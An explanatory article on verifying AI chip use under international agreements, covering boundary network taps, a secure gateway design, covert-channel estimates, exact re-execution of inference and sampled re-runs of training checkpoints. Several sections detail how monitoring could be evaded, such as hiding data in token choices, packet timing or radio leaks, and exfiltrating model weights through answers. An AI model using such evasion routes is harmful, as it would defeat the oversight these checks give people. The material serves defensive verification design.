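# Why verifying AI computation at a site's network boundary is hard when training is spread across many sites

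## Checking what AI chips are used for: parties, networks and devices

Verification of AI computation means checking, from outside, what a data centre's operator has been doing with its AI chips. Governments would need it for any agreement that limits how they or their companies develop AI, since an inspector can learn almost nothing about a computation by standing next to the computer. Some proposals would put recording devices on the cables that carry data into and out of a site, meaning a single data centre or campus that guards can secure as a unit. The devices record a fingerprint of the data, and inspectors later test whether the operator's declared work accounts for it. This method suits AI models that answer requests better than it suits training. It is especially difficult to use when an operator trains one model across several distant sites, because some of the training traffic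 then passes through the monitored cables.

### The parties and the claims

The terms *prover* and *verifier* come from computer security. The prover operates the AI chips and wants to show that it is following the rules. The verifier wants proof and does not trust the prover. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow the prover to be a company or a government, and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that under some agreements each state would be both prover and verifier, proving its own compliance while checking its rival's.

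Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst of both parties. It treats the prover as a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier as a similar alliance that hopes to steal the prover's models, code and training data under cover of inspection. But both parties want to appear to honour the agreement, so each must avoid being caught even once. Random checks can therefore deter them from cheating, though such checks would do little against an open attacker.

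The agreement determines what the verifier needs to know. A ban on large training runs requires evidence that no such run took place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an operator might provide this through "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as many of the entries as it can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Other agreements might allow only listed models to run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts that approach with checking that training stays below an agreed amount of computation, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Governance frameworks already use such compute thresholds to identify high-impact models. Peigné-Lefebvre,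 Nguyen and Wang observe that these frameworks rely on developers' own reports because no technical means of verifying training exists.

Whatever the rule, Baker and colleagues break the checking into the same four jobs:

- confirm that declared models and outputs came from the computation that the prover says produced them;
- confirm that those models, data and code have the properties the rule requires;
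- confirm that known data centres did nothing beyond what the prover declared;
- confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

A prover who wants to cheat would exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. Devices on a site's cables can help only with sites the verifier knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for such devices but excludes undeclared chips from its scope. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem from verifying a declared training run across several sites, and progress on verification may not help with it.

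### Inference and a training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Running the model to get an answer is called *inference*. The software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chips run these through the model's layers, from first to last, to predict the next token. The software then adds that token to the text, and the chips repeat the process. Each run through the layers is called a *forward pass* and does not change the parameters.

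Training changes them. A training step begins with a forward pass over a batch of text whose continuation the developer already has, and the software computes a single number, the loss, for how badly the predictions missed. A *backward pass* then works from the last layer to the first and finds, for every parameter, how the loss would respond to a small change in it. This yields the *gradient*: a list of corrections, one per parameter. In the simplest form of training, if θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for a small step size, the update is

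θ(new) = θ(old) − η × g

and the next batch follows. A common rule of thumb puts the forward pass at two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and the backward pass at four, so a run costs about 6 × N × D operations for a model of N parameters trained on D tokens. A model of 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10²⁴. Compute thresholds refer to totals of this kind.

No single chip could finish such a run in a useful time. Developers therefore run many copies of the model side by side and give each copy a share of the batch. If there are K copies, copy k computes a gradient g(k) from its own share, and all of them then need the average:

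ḡ = (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(K)) / K

Every copy applies the same ḡ and so enters the next step identical to the others. Without the exchange the copies drift apart, and the developer ends up with K different models, each trained on a fraction of the data, where the aim was one model trained on all of it. The exchange is heavy. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model fills 200 gigabytes, and in ordinary training the copies combine gradients of that size at every step. (Low-communication training, which lets copies work alone for longer or compresses what they send, relaxes this considerably.)

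Inference requests don't depend on one another, so an operator can double its service by adding a second group of chips that runs its own copy of the model and has no link to the first. A large model is spread over several chips, which must exchange intermediate results very quickly even during inference, but that traffic stays within the group that holds one copy. The output sent to the customer is tiny by comparison. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allows about 250 bytes for each token sent out, nearly all of it formatting.

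### The networks inside a data centre

*Boundary traffic* passes between a site and the outside world, while *internal traffic* stays within the site. Network engineers call these "north-south" and "east-west" traffic. Internal traffic in an AI data centre runs either between chips and storage or among the chips themselves.

| Network | Carries during inference | Carries during training |
|---|---|---|
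| Boundary | prompts, answers, administrators' commands | training scripts, incoming data, diagnostics, any model sent elsewhere |
| Storage | model weights on their way to the chips | training data; checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model |
| Chip to chip | intermediate results within one copy of the model | intermediate results, and gradients between copies |

The kinds of traffic in the table differ in volume by orders of magnitude, with the heaviest flow among the chips. Some data centres give each kind its own switches. In others, storage and boundary traffic share switches, and a verifier must then make sure that every path it cares about passes through a recording device.

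A site's network boundary is attractive to a verifier because all communication with the outside must cross it, usually on a few optical fibres. Cankaya argues that perfect capture at the boundary would make any other recording unnecessary, since the prover's instructions, inputs and results all have to cross it. This holds only if data has no other way into or out of the site.

The placement of the boundary also matters. For inference, Cankaya would draw it around groups of just a few hundred chips, so that the fast traffic each copy of the model needs stays inside. For training, the boundary may have to enclose every chip in the run, or else the verifier must record gradients and checkpoints as they cross it. This choice is unavoidable when two distant sites share a run, because gradients, or the compressed updates that replace them, cross the boundary at both sites.

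### What "hardware verification" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and they ask the verifier to trust very different things.

An AI chip can be built to attest to the software it has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts, its circuitry computes a fingerprint of the software and signs a statement of the result with the key, so an outsider can check what the chip was set up to run. Some of Nvidia's AI chips already have related features, called Confidential Computing. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending the idea to a whole data centre by linking its components' attestations with tamper-evident cameras and access logs.

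According to Baker and colleagues, on-chip features give the greatest transparency into what a chip does. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer, the factory, the low-level software and the secrecy of the key that signs the chip's reports. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access could extract such keys. They are discussing chips that report their location, but the same weakness applies to chips that report what they did, because the prover has physical access to every chip it owns and could use an extracted key to sign any statement.

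**An external tap that signs hash commitments.** A *network tap* is a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through. Here it computes a *hash* of each stretch of data, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash, so the prover cannot substitute other data later. The tap signs the hashes and sends only these to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover must give the matching data to a secure checking facility. Machines there confirm the match and rerun the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded output.

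A verifier checking traffic at the network boundary needs to trust the taps, which it may build itself, and its own equipment in the checking facility, but none of the AI chips in the building. It also needs to be sure that no spare cable, radio signal or power line carries data around the taps. Cryptography can't establish this, so it requires guards, cameras and wiring inspections. Undeclared information could still travel through a covert channel, hidden inside traffic that looks legitimate. The gateway from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues is meant to close such channels.

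**A device that enforces a bandwidth limit** does not need to read the traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else, which could carry the tokens of inference but not the gradients of training. They think that minor modifications to existing technology would be enough, along with physical access and monitoring, and the prover would not have to show anyone its code. The verifier must trust that nobody can raise the cap or run a cable around the device, and that nobody will find a way to usefully train a large model over such a slow link. A new training algorithm could make the second assumption false even if every device worked perfectly and nobody tampered with it.

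Actual proposals mix these approaches. The "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, is a tamper-resistant processor mounted beside an AI chip. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the processor might compare the chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips it can exchange data with. It would combine inspection with enforcement, and the verifier would have to trust it to do both.

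### Why taps appeal to rivals

Suppose the United States and China each want to check the other's data centres. Cankaya's working rule is that neither side should rely on any processor made outside its own country, even one that its experts have inspected. One reason is that researchers have shown that a manufacturer can build a backdoor into a chip by altering the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to spot even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

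With a tap, neither party has to trust the other's processors, because each can rely on its own. The verifier supplies the tap. The prover, who fears that the tap will leak secrets, puts an optical splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre. The simplest splitters are strands of glass fused together, which divide the light so that both parties receive the same signal. The prover already has the original traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. Both sides need to inspect only passive parts, such as glass and cabling, and the enclosure around them. The added physical security is a real burden, but people know how to guard a building, and there is no accepted way to prove that another party's processor is trustworthy.

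Network taps could also be deployed sooner than new chip features, because they go on the cables of existing data centres. New AI hardware takes years to design and deliver, and Baker and colleagues note that a scheme based on chip features might require replacing insecure chips already in service. Cankaya estimates the cost of boundary taps at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre they monitor, against roughly 0.2% to 1.5% for sampling the optical links between chips. The boundary estimate includes capacity for a hundred times the traffic that customer requests would generate. That may not be enough, since Cankaya lists as an open question what traffic actually crosses the edge of an AI data centre.

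Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, already uses dozens of tapping devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic for regulatory purposes, and some of the parties have reason to hide what they do. This is evidence that the electronics can keep up with network traffic. It is much weaker evidence that the taps would be secure under a treaty, because the exchange taps its own network, while a treaty's taps would be in a building owned by the party with something to hide.

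Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a largely independent way of getting assurance. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps, and analogue sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues hold that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. However, they think a determined prover could probably get round the chip- and device-based layers until much more research is done. Their tap layer intercepts data exchanged *between chips*, and they consider it an unsolved problem to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work. A tap at the site's boundary is cheaper and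 simpler but provides less evidence. It doesn't prevent the prover from running hidden work on the chips, and is meant instead to stop the results from getting out.

### How far the engineering has got

Nobody has deployed a system of this kind under a treaty. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation with the means available when they wrote, but that a few years of serious effort could change this. Their proposals included purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks.

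Some of that effort has begun. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop run by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The organisers' recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), lists sessions on confidential computing, recomputation, analogue sensors and cryptographic proofs, among other methods. By August the subject had reached the general press, with TIME reporting on what it called a small group of engineers (Perrigo, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, 2026).

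The hardware is at the pilot stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published a specification for their gateway and expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The engineering firm Amodo has gone further towards a working system. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and has separate projects on hashing network packets, designing taps and wiping memory. The pilot's recomputation method, DiFR, checks inference, so a success would provide little evidence about verifying training. The pilot is also far smaller than the largest data centres, which have hundreds of thousands of chips.

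*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview from early December whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that the technical verification tools are not ready to deploy. If that is right, governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The data centres could start up again once working verification tools were available.

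## Why a monitored boundary suits inference

The case for checking a site at its boundary is that an operator gains nothing from a forbidden job if it cannot get the results out unnoticed. This argument has four premises:

1. All traffic between the site and the outside world passes a tap.
2. There is little enough of this traffic to record and keep.
3. The verifier can re-execute the declared work to explain the record.
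4. Whatever the operator could still hide is too small to matter.

Cankaya's standard for premise 4 is that the verifier should be very likely to catch any evasion unless it is "too small to be consequential", so the seal does not have to be perfect.

Most of the checking is done on outgoing traffic. Users can put anything in a prompt, so nobody can rule out hidden instructions, and Cankaya and colleagues do not try to limit what enters a site this way. An answer is much more constrained, because it should follow from the prompt, the model and the settings. A verifier with access to all three can work out what the answer should have been.

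### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues call their design for the tap and its surrounding equipment the Secure Gateway Device. It usually sits just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the operator keeps the keys so a checking facility can read the data later. All traffic crosses the device in packets, each with a payload (the content) and headers, which hold addresses and other details the network needs for delivery.

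Some header fields have no single correct value, so the software at either end picks one, and that choice could carry a message. The device could overwrite these fields by a fixed rule, but predictable values would make it easier for attackers to hijack connections, so it needs random values that neither party has chosen. The prover and the verifier each supply a number generator. Both generators commit to a value before either reveals one, and the device then combines the two values bit by bit. Neither party can control the result, because each must commit before seeing the other's value. The generators do this in bulk before any packet arrives, so no packet has to wait.

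A component called an active warden overwrites each packet's free header fields with these numbers and sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values, at about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, it collects packets for 10 milliseconds at a time. A model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would hardly notice the delay.

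The device then hashes the payloads in groups. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave the site one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. The operator keeps an index of which answers each hash covers. Smaller groups mean more hashes to store, but larger groups mean more work for each check. With a single hash for a month's traffic, the verifier would have to re-run the whole month's inference.

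Very small groups would also put the operator's secrets at risk. A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible one-token message in advance and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work through every plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or letting each hash cover many packets.

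The hashes travel to the verifier on their own fibre, and an optical splitter gives the prover a copy to check. That copy would not expose a message hidden in the timing of the hashes or in the light itself, so the hashes also pass through a re-timing unit that the prover controls. Because the prover could use this unit to alter the hashes, a second splitter after it sends a copy back to the verifier's hashing processor, which confirms that nothing has changed. The device attaches no timestamps, because their last digits could hide information, so each party notes when the hashes arrive.

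The verifier issues its challenges later, perhaps months later, by sending its choice of hashes into the checking facility over a one-way link. The prover supplies the matching data, the relevant index entries and a record of how it ran the work. In Cankaya's design, all of this goes to at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster runs the whole check and compares its verdict with those of the others. The machines that re-run the model never receive the output that the prover claimed, so a compromised machine cannot repeat it. If the check passes, the facility discloses only which hashes it checked.

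A prover that cannot produce data to match a hash fails the challenge. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, but a cheating prover could also pass off a real violation as a malfunction. The parties would have to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating, which nobody has yet worked out.

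Most of the components exist separately. Researchers at Rice University, for example, built an active warden by reprogramming a network switch, and it kept up with a 100-gigabit link. A treaty would probably need a warden built from purpose-made circuitry, which does not yet exist. The complete gateway, with each side's processors checking the other's, is also untested.

### How much traffic there is

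Inference does best on premise 2, that there is little enough traffic to record and keep. Cankaya takes the example of 32 servers that together hold 256 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). The speeds come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has published figures for its own service. DeepSeek uses some servers to read prompts and others to write answers. In the same proportions, 26 of the 32 servers would write answers at about 14,800 tokens per second each, or 385,000 tokens per second in total. At 250 bytes per token, including packaging:

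385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such groups and sends out about 600 gigabits per second in total. A cheap 10-gigabit network card could monitor one group with capacity to spare. Prompts add less than 2 megabytes per second per group, because each prompt arrives as a single piece of text instead of being packaged token by token.

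Cankaya estimates that the taps would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site, even with capacity for a hundred times this traffic. Handling that much, 60 terabits per second, would require about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, totaling $885,000. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 site, with 200,000 GPUs, cost $9.3 billion. Cankaya's estimate covers only materials, not guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the taps. The taps must also be very reliable, because a failed one would cut off every chip behind it, and Cankaya puts the revenue from one 256-GPU group at about $100,000 a day.

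Storage is affordable too. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with 200 bytes per token. A year's output would take up 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 28-terabyte hard drives. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. If the device hashed every token separately, the verifier would need to store another 200 petabytes of hashes. Compression and larger hash groups could reduce both amounts by orders of magnitude.

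### How many checks are enough

The verifier can re-run a small sample of this record and still have a good chance of catching a cheat. Suppose that a fraction p of the records are false and that the verifier picks k of them at random. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all k picks miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

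If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks, (0.999)^3,200 is about 0.04, and the chance of detection is 96%. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a site that answers ten times as many requests needs no more checks to give the same assurance about p. Cankaya gives the chance of detection for other sample sizes:

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
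|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

However, p is a percentage, and the verifier may care more about the absolute amount of cheating. If an operator falsifies the records of 100 GPUs, that is 0.1% of the records at a site with 100,000 GPUs. At a site twice as large, it is 0.05%, and 3,200 checks would catch it 80% of the time. The formula also assumes that the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will pick, and that every check of a false record exposes it. The formula does not cover a hidden job that sends nothing out, because there is no record of it to check.

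The checks need little computing. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Re-running them would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. Processing those tokens with the same model would take about 100,000 times as much computing. A few dozen ordinary server processors could do a day's checks, even if they had to imitate the rounding of AI chips in software.

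The 3,200 requests in that estimate come from 50 batches, each a set of 64 requests that the chips process together. They count as 3,200 independent checks only if the false records are scattered among the batches. If an operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would in effect have 50 checks, which would detect a 0.1% rate of cheating only 5% of the time. The verifier could avoid this by taking one request from each of 3,200 batches.

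### Why an honest re-run can differ

Premise 3, that the verifier can re-execute declared work to explain the record, is less straightforward. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but a verifier who knows the seed, the starting number used to generate the randomness, can repeat the same choices. Rounding is harder to reproduce. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests in the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost tied.

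*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much data an attacker could hide behind these differences. The attacker in the paper takes over a company's inference server and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. To detect this, a trusted server processes the prompt and answer together and computes, in one pass, which token the model should have produced at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again, and one mismatch does not throw off the check of every later token. The software then estimates how likely it is that rounding alone led to each token the inference server sent, and flags the implausible ones.

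In experiments, rounding left more than one possible choice for only about 2% of tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with public weights, the checks reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what unchecked tokens could carry, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. Stealing a model this way would therefore take over 200 times as long.

Under a treaty, the operator is the suspect, and it both chooses the model and runs the server. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method does not protect against a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour. Besides answers, administrators' sessions and equipment readings also cross the boundary, and nobody can check a temperature reading by re-running a computation. An agreement would have to limit how much of this data the operator may send and in what format.

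### What an operator could still hide

A 200-fold reduction is valuable to a company that wants time to notice a thief. It does less for a treaty, because a large site sends out so many tokens that even a small amount of hidden information in each one adds up. Cankaya and colleagues work out how much. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bit. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

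200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 megabits per second

At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU works at full capacity and the operator exploits every answer as far as the checks allow.

Smaller sites have the same problem. Cankaya allows 16 to 32 bits to send one hidden token. If each honest token carries 0.1 hidden bit, the operator could send one hidden token for every 160 to 320 honest ones, or 0.3% to 0.6% of the site's output, whatever its size. Cankaya's example of a leak worth preventing, admittedly somewhat arbitrary, is 0.1% of output. By that measure, premise 4 fails if the verifier has to tolerate ordinary rounding differences.

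The other channels that Cankaya and colleagues estimate are mostly far smaller:

| Kind of channel | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in answers, with approximate re-execution | about 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs |
| Order of packets from different connections | potentially very large unless the gateway fixes the order |
| Number of packets released at a time | about 2 kilobits per second on a 100-gigabit link, unless the gateway fixes the number |
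| Faked hardware failures | about 1 kilobit per day for 200,000 GPUs |

If the gateway fixes both the order and the number of packets, the operator can signal through packet timing only by opening and closing connections. Physical leaks bypass the gateway, so they count against premise 1, that all traffic passes a tap. In laboratory tests, radio emissions from a computer's memory have carried about 1 kilobit per second over 3 metres and about 100 bits per second over 7 metres. Cankaya thinks keeping physical leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

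### Exact re-execution

The 0.1 bit per token exists only because the verifier has to accept small mismatches. Cankaya argues that it need not accept any, because the rounding only looks random. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and the shape of the data, so the same conditions should give the same result down to the last bit. Tests on rented Nvidia GPUs bore this out for two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without any special settings. To reproduce an answer exactly, the verifier has to know

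- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the operator divided the model among its chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any test.

The exceptions came from atomic operations, routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya found them in some software for unpacking compressed weights, and an operator could use other software instead.

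The verifier might not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters. In one comparison, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly.

Other developers have changed the inference software so that batch size no longer affects the result. An early version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. This change simplifies re-execution but removes one way to detect undeclared requests. With ordinary software, adding an undeclared request to a batch changes the batch size, which usually changes the rounding errors in the other answers. A verifier might therefore prefer the operator to keep using ordinary software.

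Exact re-execution would make premise 4 much easier to defend. The verifier would detect any altered token in an answer it checked, so an operator hiding information in answers would have to hope that the verifier checked none of them. If the operator used 0.1% of the answers from a 200,000-GPU site and packed the full 17 bits into each of their tokens, it could send about 7 megabits per second and would need almost two weeks to get a terabyte out. If the verifier made 3,200 checks a day, the operator would have a 4% chance of escaping detection on the first day and almost no chance of lasting two weeks.

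The evidence has gaps. Most leading models are now "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya ran them repeatedly on the same setup, but the imitation program does not yet cover them. All the tests used Nvidia hardware, and none involved training, where atomic operations can enter at more points.

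The results are much worse when the original run and the re-run differ numerically. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) replayed honest answers from four models and found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch. When the paper applied the token classification from Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first token rated dangerous, nearly every honest series of 250 answers triggered a false alarm.

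Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own method accumulates evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. But with one model, when the attacker knew the seed, it never detected a leak of 0.03 bit per token within 250 answers. An operator under a treaty would know the seed because it runs the server. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, a leak of 0.03 bit per token would amount to about 12 megabits per second. Such a site produces 250 answers almost at once, so longer monitoring might catch the leak, but they did not test this.

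Even with exact re-execution, the operator could still hide one kind of job, which needs a great deal of computing but produces a very short result. A few hundred bits might be enough to report which of several experiments worked, and Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile. To catch such jobs, they would add checks inside the site on how much computing the chips have actually done.

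## Training inside a single site

When a training run stays inside one site, very little data crosses the boundary. Code and training data go in, diagnostics such as the loss come out during the run, and the finished model comes out at the end. Gradients pass only between chips within the site. Premise 1, that all traffic passes a tap, is therefore no harder to meet than it is for inference, and premise 2, that there is little enough traffic to record, is easier to meet.

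Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens requires 40 terabytes of text, at 4 bytes per token. Over a 90-day run, the site would receive that text at an average of 41 megabits per second. The finished weights take up 200 gigabytes. A site that uses 200,000 GPUs to answer requests sends out that much data every three seconds.

Premise 4, that whatever the operator could still hide is too small to matter, is also easier to satisfy at a site that only trains. Such a site sends out no answers, which would otherwise be the operator's largest place to hide data. Cankaya guesses that about 100 bits per second of hidden capacity would remain at the boundary if the verifier fixed the format and order of everything else. At that rate, smuggling out a 200-gigabyte model would take about 500 years. If the site also served customers and the verifier tolerated rounding differences,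 it would take 11 hours at the 40 megabits per second calculated for inference.

However, the finished weights can carry hidden data. If the verifier accepts any value for the last bit of each parameter, a model of this size has room for 12.5 gigabytes of it. The operator could also train a forbidden model, use it inside the site and send out only short conclusions.

Training differs most from inference on premise 3, that the verifier can re-execute the declared work. An answer depends on one prompt and a fixed set of weights. A finished model depends on every step of its training, so a verifier with only the boundary record would have to repeat the whole run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A check that takes less computation requires evidence from inside the site.

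### Taps inside the site

Cankaya considers two places for internal taps:

| Place | What the taps see | Coverage | Cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips and storage | training data and weights loaded, checkpoints saved | everything, as hashes | about 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | gradients and, at lower levels of the network, intermediate results | random samples | about 0.2–1.5% |

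The storage estimate is $35,000 to $60,000 of equipment for each group of 256 GPUs, and each group costs about $12 million. Some sites would also have to replace optical parts that don't work with taps, at roughly $40,000 per group, which would bring the total to 0.6–0.8% of the group's cost. An appendix to the same post gives 0.6–0.75% before any replacement, but its own components add up to less. Storage traffic comes in bursts, with DeepSeek's file system averaging about 3 gigabytes per second and peaking at about 40. Several groups could therefore share the hashing equipment, as long as the operator did not run all its storage links at full speed at the same time.

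If the verifier already holds the hashes of everything saved on a given day, the operator cannot fabricate a checkpoint months later and claim it was saved that day, so the timing of checkpoints is valuable evidence.

Traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full. The links that join one 256-GPU group to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group. The operator could not tell which link was being recorded, so any gradient might be sampled. A gradient contains so many numbers that it effectively identifies the weights and data that produced it, and the verifier could check it by re-running that part of the declared work. The recorder might have to keep the sampled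 numbers themselves rather than a hash of them. The operator can't store all this traffic, so it would have to reconstruct the numbers, and a reconstruction with even small errors would not match the hash.

Samples from these links could also expose a second, undeclared run on chips the operator claimed were idle, since copies of a model in different groups have to exchange gradients. However, the splitters take some of the light from each link, and data from Meta's network suggests that even a small loss would noticeably increase link failures. A brief failure can disrupt a whole training job. Amodo is investigating whether splitters work under realistic conditions.

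The taps also miss some traffic. Splitters work only on light, and Nvidia links the 72 GPUs in some of its racks with copper. To tap copper, someone has to read the electrical signal and resend it, or the manufacturer has to build a copying port into its switches. Cankaya expects either approach to need a supplier's cooperation and at least a year before manufacturing could start. Nvidia plans racks of 576 GPUs, and Cankaya estimates that one such rack could train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026. Google already links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips into a single pod, and a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through a tap placed between pods.

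In these cases the verifier would have to rely on the boundary and storage taps, and a determined operator could leave little for the storage taps to record. The planned 576-GPU rack would have about 150 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the 40 terabytes of text in the example and everything else needed to train the model. The operator could load the data once, under a false description, and never save a checkpoint, though it would then risk losing the whole run to a single crash.

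### Re-running part of a run

A verifier with access to checkpoints does not need to repeat a whole run. Jia and colleagues proposed checking samples of training this way in 2021, in a protocol called proof-of-learning, and Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to rules on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

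1. Before training, the prover commits to the code, the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and gives the verifier a hash of each one.
3. After the run, the verifier chooses some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The prover supplies the checkpoint and data for each chosen segment to a secure facility, which re-runs the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

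A checkpoint must include the weights, the *optimiser state*, the position in the data and the state of any random number generators. The optimiser state holds running averages of past gradients, which most developers' training methods use to adjust each correction to the weights. Without it, a re-run would diverge from the original at the first step. With this checkpoint, the facility has everything that determines the next step, provided that no updates arrive from other sites.

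The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts from the exact checkpoint where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends at the model that left the site. Otherwise the prover could submit honest segments from one run and the finished model from another. Baker and colleagues add that the starting weights and the data order should be verifiably random. If the prover could choose the starting weights, it could begin with a model it had trained in secret and leave that computation out of its declaration.

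*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) tested how well re-running random segments catches a fabricated run. The simulated cheat trained honestly for part of the run, then submitted its last real checkpoint for every remaining segment. By the formula used for inference records, re-running 10 segments should let at most 35% of cheats pass when a tenth of the run is fake, and at most 3% when three tenths are. In the experiments, 31–49% passed when a tenth was fake, 2–4% when three tenths were, and none when half was. Re-running 29 segments would catch a run that was one-tenth fake 95% of the time.

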